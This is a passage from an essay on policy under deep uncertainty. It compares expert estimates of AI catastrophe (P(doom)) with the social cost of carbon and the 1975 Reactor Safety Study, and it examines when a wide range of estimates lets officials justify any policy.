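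Pindyck instead asked experts how likely climate change was to cause extreme economic losses, and how much the world would have to cut emissions to prevent them. Their answers implied an average cost of $200 a tonne or more, though the experts differed widely. When he dropped the outliers and kept only the experts who were confident in their answers, the figure fell to between $80 and $100. His method avoids the arbitrary equations, but the result still depends on whose answers he includes, as it does with AI.

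Estimates of AI catastrophe resemble estimates of the social cost of carbon. In both cases, the most important inputs are the hardest to observe, rare disasters account for much of the expected loss, and officials often have a preferred policy before they see the number. The AI estimates are worse in one respect, because a bare P(doom), such as Hinton's 10% to 20%, can't be traced to its assumptions. With the social cost of carbon, anyone can rerun the DICE model with a different discount rate and see that the rate, not the climate science, explains most of a change in the estimate.

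However, much of the change in the carbon figure came from value judgments about how much foreigners and future people count. These judgments affect the loss L more than the probability p, so a government that published a single official P(doom) could still change L by changing them.

### What survived of the Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear regulators once faced a spread as wide as the one for AI. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a dispute in the late 1960s about how likely a reactor's emergency shutdown system was to fail when needed. General Electric, which sold reactors, put the odds below one in 400 trillion. Staff at the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated the industry, put them at about one in 1,000. The two figures differ by more than eleven orders of magnitude. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the commission, called the company's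 estimate "nonsense". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain who had no reactors to sell gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000, a spread of two orders of magnitude.

In 1972 the commission hired Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to estimate the overall risk of reactor accidents. His team broke each possible accident into chains of failing pumps, valves and power supplies, and combined the probabilities of those failures. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 for each reactor each year. Critics had reason to suspect the result, because the commission had wanted an answer to a 1957 study which estimated that an accident could kill 3,400 people.

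The physicist Harold Lewis led a review of the study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) couldn't tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a meltdown was too high or too low. They were certain that its error bands were too narrow, but added, "We cannot say by how much." They blamed thin data, poor statistics and a failure to account properly for single causes that could disable several safety systems at once. They also complained that people had misused the study's summary to argue that reactors were acceptably safe.

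Even the industry's defenders partly agreed. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* drew on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute. It concluded that the Reactor Safety Study had most likely overstated the average risk by a factor of 12, but had made its error bars too small by a factor of 13.

Lewis and colleagues nevertheless judged the method sound and wanted regulators to use it more. They thought it could be useful even where analysts could only bound a probability, as long as the analysts reported the results properly and stated the limits of their knowledge "without pressure to quantify (other than bounding) that which is unquantifiable". One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience had already shown.

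In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and accepted that the study's peer review had been inadequate. According to the anti-nuclear group WISE International, the Commission also said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. But it kept the study's method and its account of how accidents could develop. Ten years later it published a draft of a successor study covering five American plants, and had outside experts review the draft too.

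The study had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed a lot to the total risk. Lewis and colleagues criticised regulators for giving these too little attention. A minor fault, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island two months after the commission's statement. Wellock credits the study with identifying the key weaknesses behind the accident.

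The ranking of accidents was useful even though the total was unreliable. If analysts overstate every probability by a factor of 12, the total is too high by a factor of 12, but the order of the accidents stays the same. Errors that affect some accidents more than others could change the order, and the reviewers did doubt the study's claim that fires and earthquakes hardly mattered.

A model of AI catastrophe might similarly help a government decide which safeguards to fund first, but there is less reason to trust its ranking. Rasmussen's team had failure records for many reactor parts, and each year of operation produced more, while the probabilities in a model like Carlsmith's rest mostly on opinion. The reviewers of Carlsmith's report disagreed about which step was least likely, as well as about the total probability.

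### A single number can be chosen too

The problem described in the four-step charge against ranges also arises with single numbers, such as General Electric's one in 400 trillion and the figures of $1 and $190 a tonne. An official who can pick a convenient point from a published range can also pick a convenient expert, and the public may then never learn that other experts disagreed.

Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, makes the general case against false precision in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011). He starts from what he calls the law of decreasing credibility, which is that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. Weak assumptions usually support only a range, so analysts who want a single number have to make stronger ones. They often do this because the public or their employer expects a definite answer.

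One of Manski's examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which predicts the effect of each major bill on the federal budget over ten years and usually gives one figure. In 2010 it predicted that the health-care reform would reduce deficits by $138 billion. That figure depended on how employers, patients and later Congresses would behave, which nobody could predict that precisely. Manski also describes "dueling certitudes", in which researchers use the same data with different assumptions and reach exact but opposite conclusions. Researchers have done this for decades in studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. Readers then pick the study they like, just as critics of wide ranges say readers pick a point from a range.

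Manski wants analysts to report the range that credible assumptions support and leave the choice of a decision rule to elected officials, who can defend it in public. A common objection is that officials won't accept ranges. In a story Manski retells, President Lyndon Johnson responded to a range of economic forecasts by saying, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Vivalt and Coville's experiment suggests that many officials can use an interval when given one, although few of the participants had as many demands on their time as a president.

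Ranges don't necessarily damage public trust either. In a study of sea-level forecasts reported by PreventionWeb, adding a best and a worst case to the most likely figure raised the share of people with high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points. But *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019) found no such gain when the message added that storm surges made the full effect unpredictable. An honest account of AI risk would probably need a similar admission.

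Manski's argument gives stronger support for publishing the range than guidance on what happens next. Publishing the range makes it easier to notice when someone picks an estimate selectively. If the published range is 0.1% to 50%, a minister who acts on 3% has to expect to be asked why, while one who published only the 3% may never be asked. But somebody still has to ask and be able to insist on an answer.

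American courts have sometimes rejected the government's estimates of the harm from greenhouse gas emissions. In the 2000s, the federal agency that sets fuel-economy standards valued the benefit of lower carbon emissions at zero because published estimates varied so widely. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2008, accepting that there was a range of values but saying that the value was "certainly not zero". In 2020, another federal court overturned the repeal of a methane rule, partly because the government had counted only harm to the United States.

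The 2008 ruling is a counterexample to the claim that a wide range rules nothing out. The agency didn't have to adopt a particular value, but it could no longer act as if the harm didn't exist. The same reasoning would be harder to apply to AI, because some published estimates are so close to zero that rounding them down would change few decisions. A court would first have to decide whether those estimates had enough support to be considered.

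### When the charge succeeds

The charge that wide ranges license any policy is right about a decision if three conditions hold: the threshold for action lies within the range, officials can choose whose estimates count and which decision rule to use after they know which answer helps them, and no court, auditor or opposition party can make them justify those choices. These conditions seem roughly to hold today for a halt to AI development. Legislators who quote a P(doom) as a warning, or to support a position they already hold, seldom have to explain why they chose one expert over another.

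The charge that a wide range of estimates can justify any policy is wrong when a policy is worth its cost at every estimate with serious support. The safety programme is worth its cost across the middle half of the AI experts' estimates. An official could reject it only by relying on much lower estimates, or by disputing its cost or how much risk it would remove, and critics could challenge any of these arguments.

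A government could also limit its own discretion by publishing, before it commissions new forecasts, whose estimates it will count, how it will combine them, and what result would make it start or stop a policy. The Future Fund's prize limits did only part of this, because the fund never said which grants would change. A later administration could still rewrite the rules, as happened with carbon, but it would have to do so in public, and people could see which change had altered the decision.
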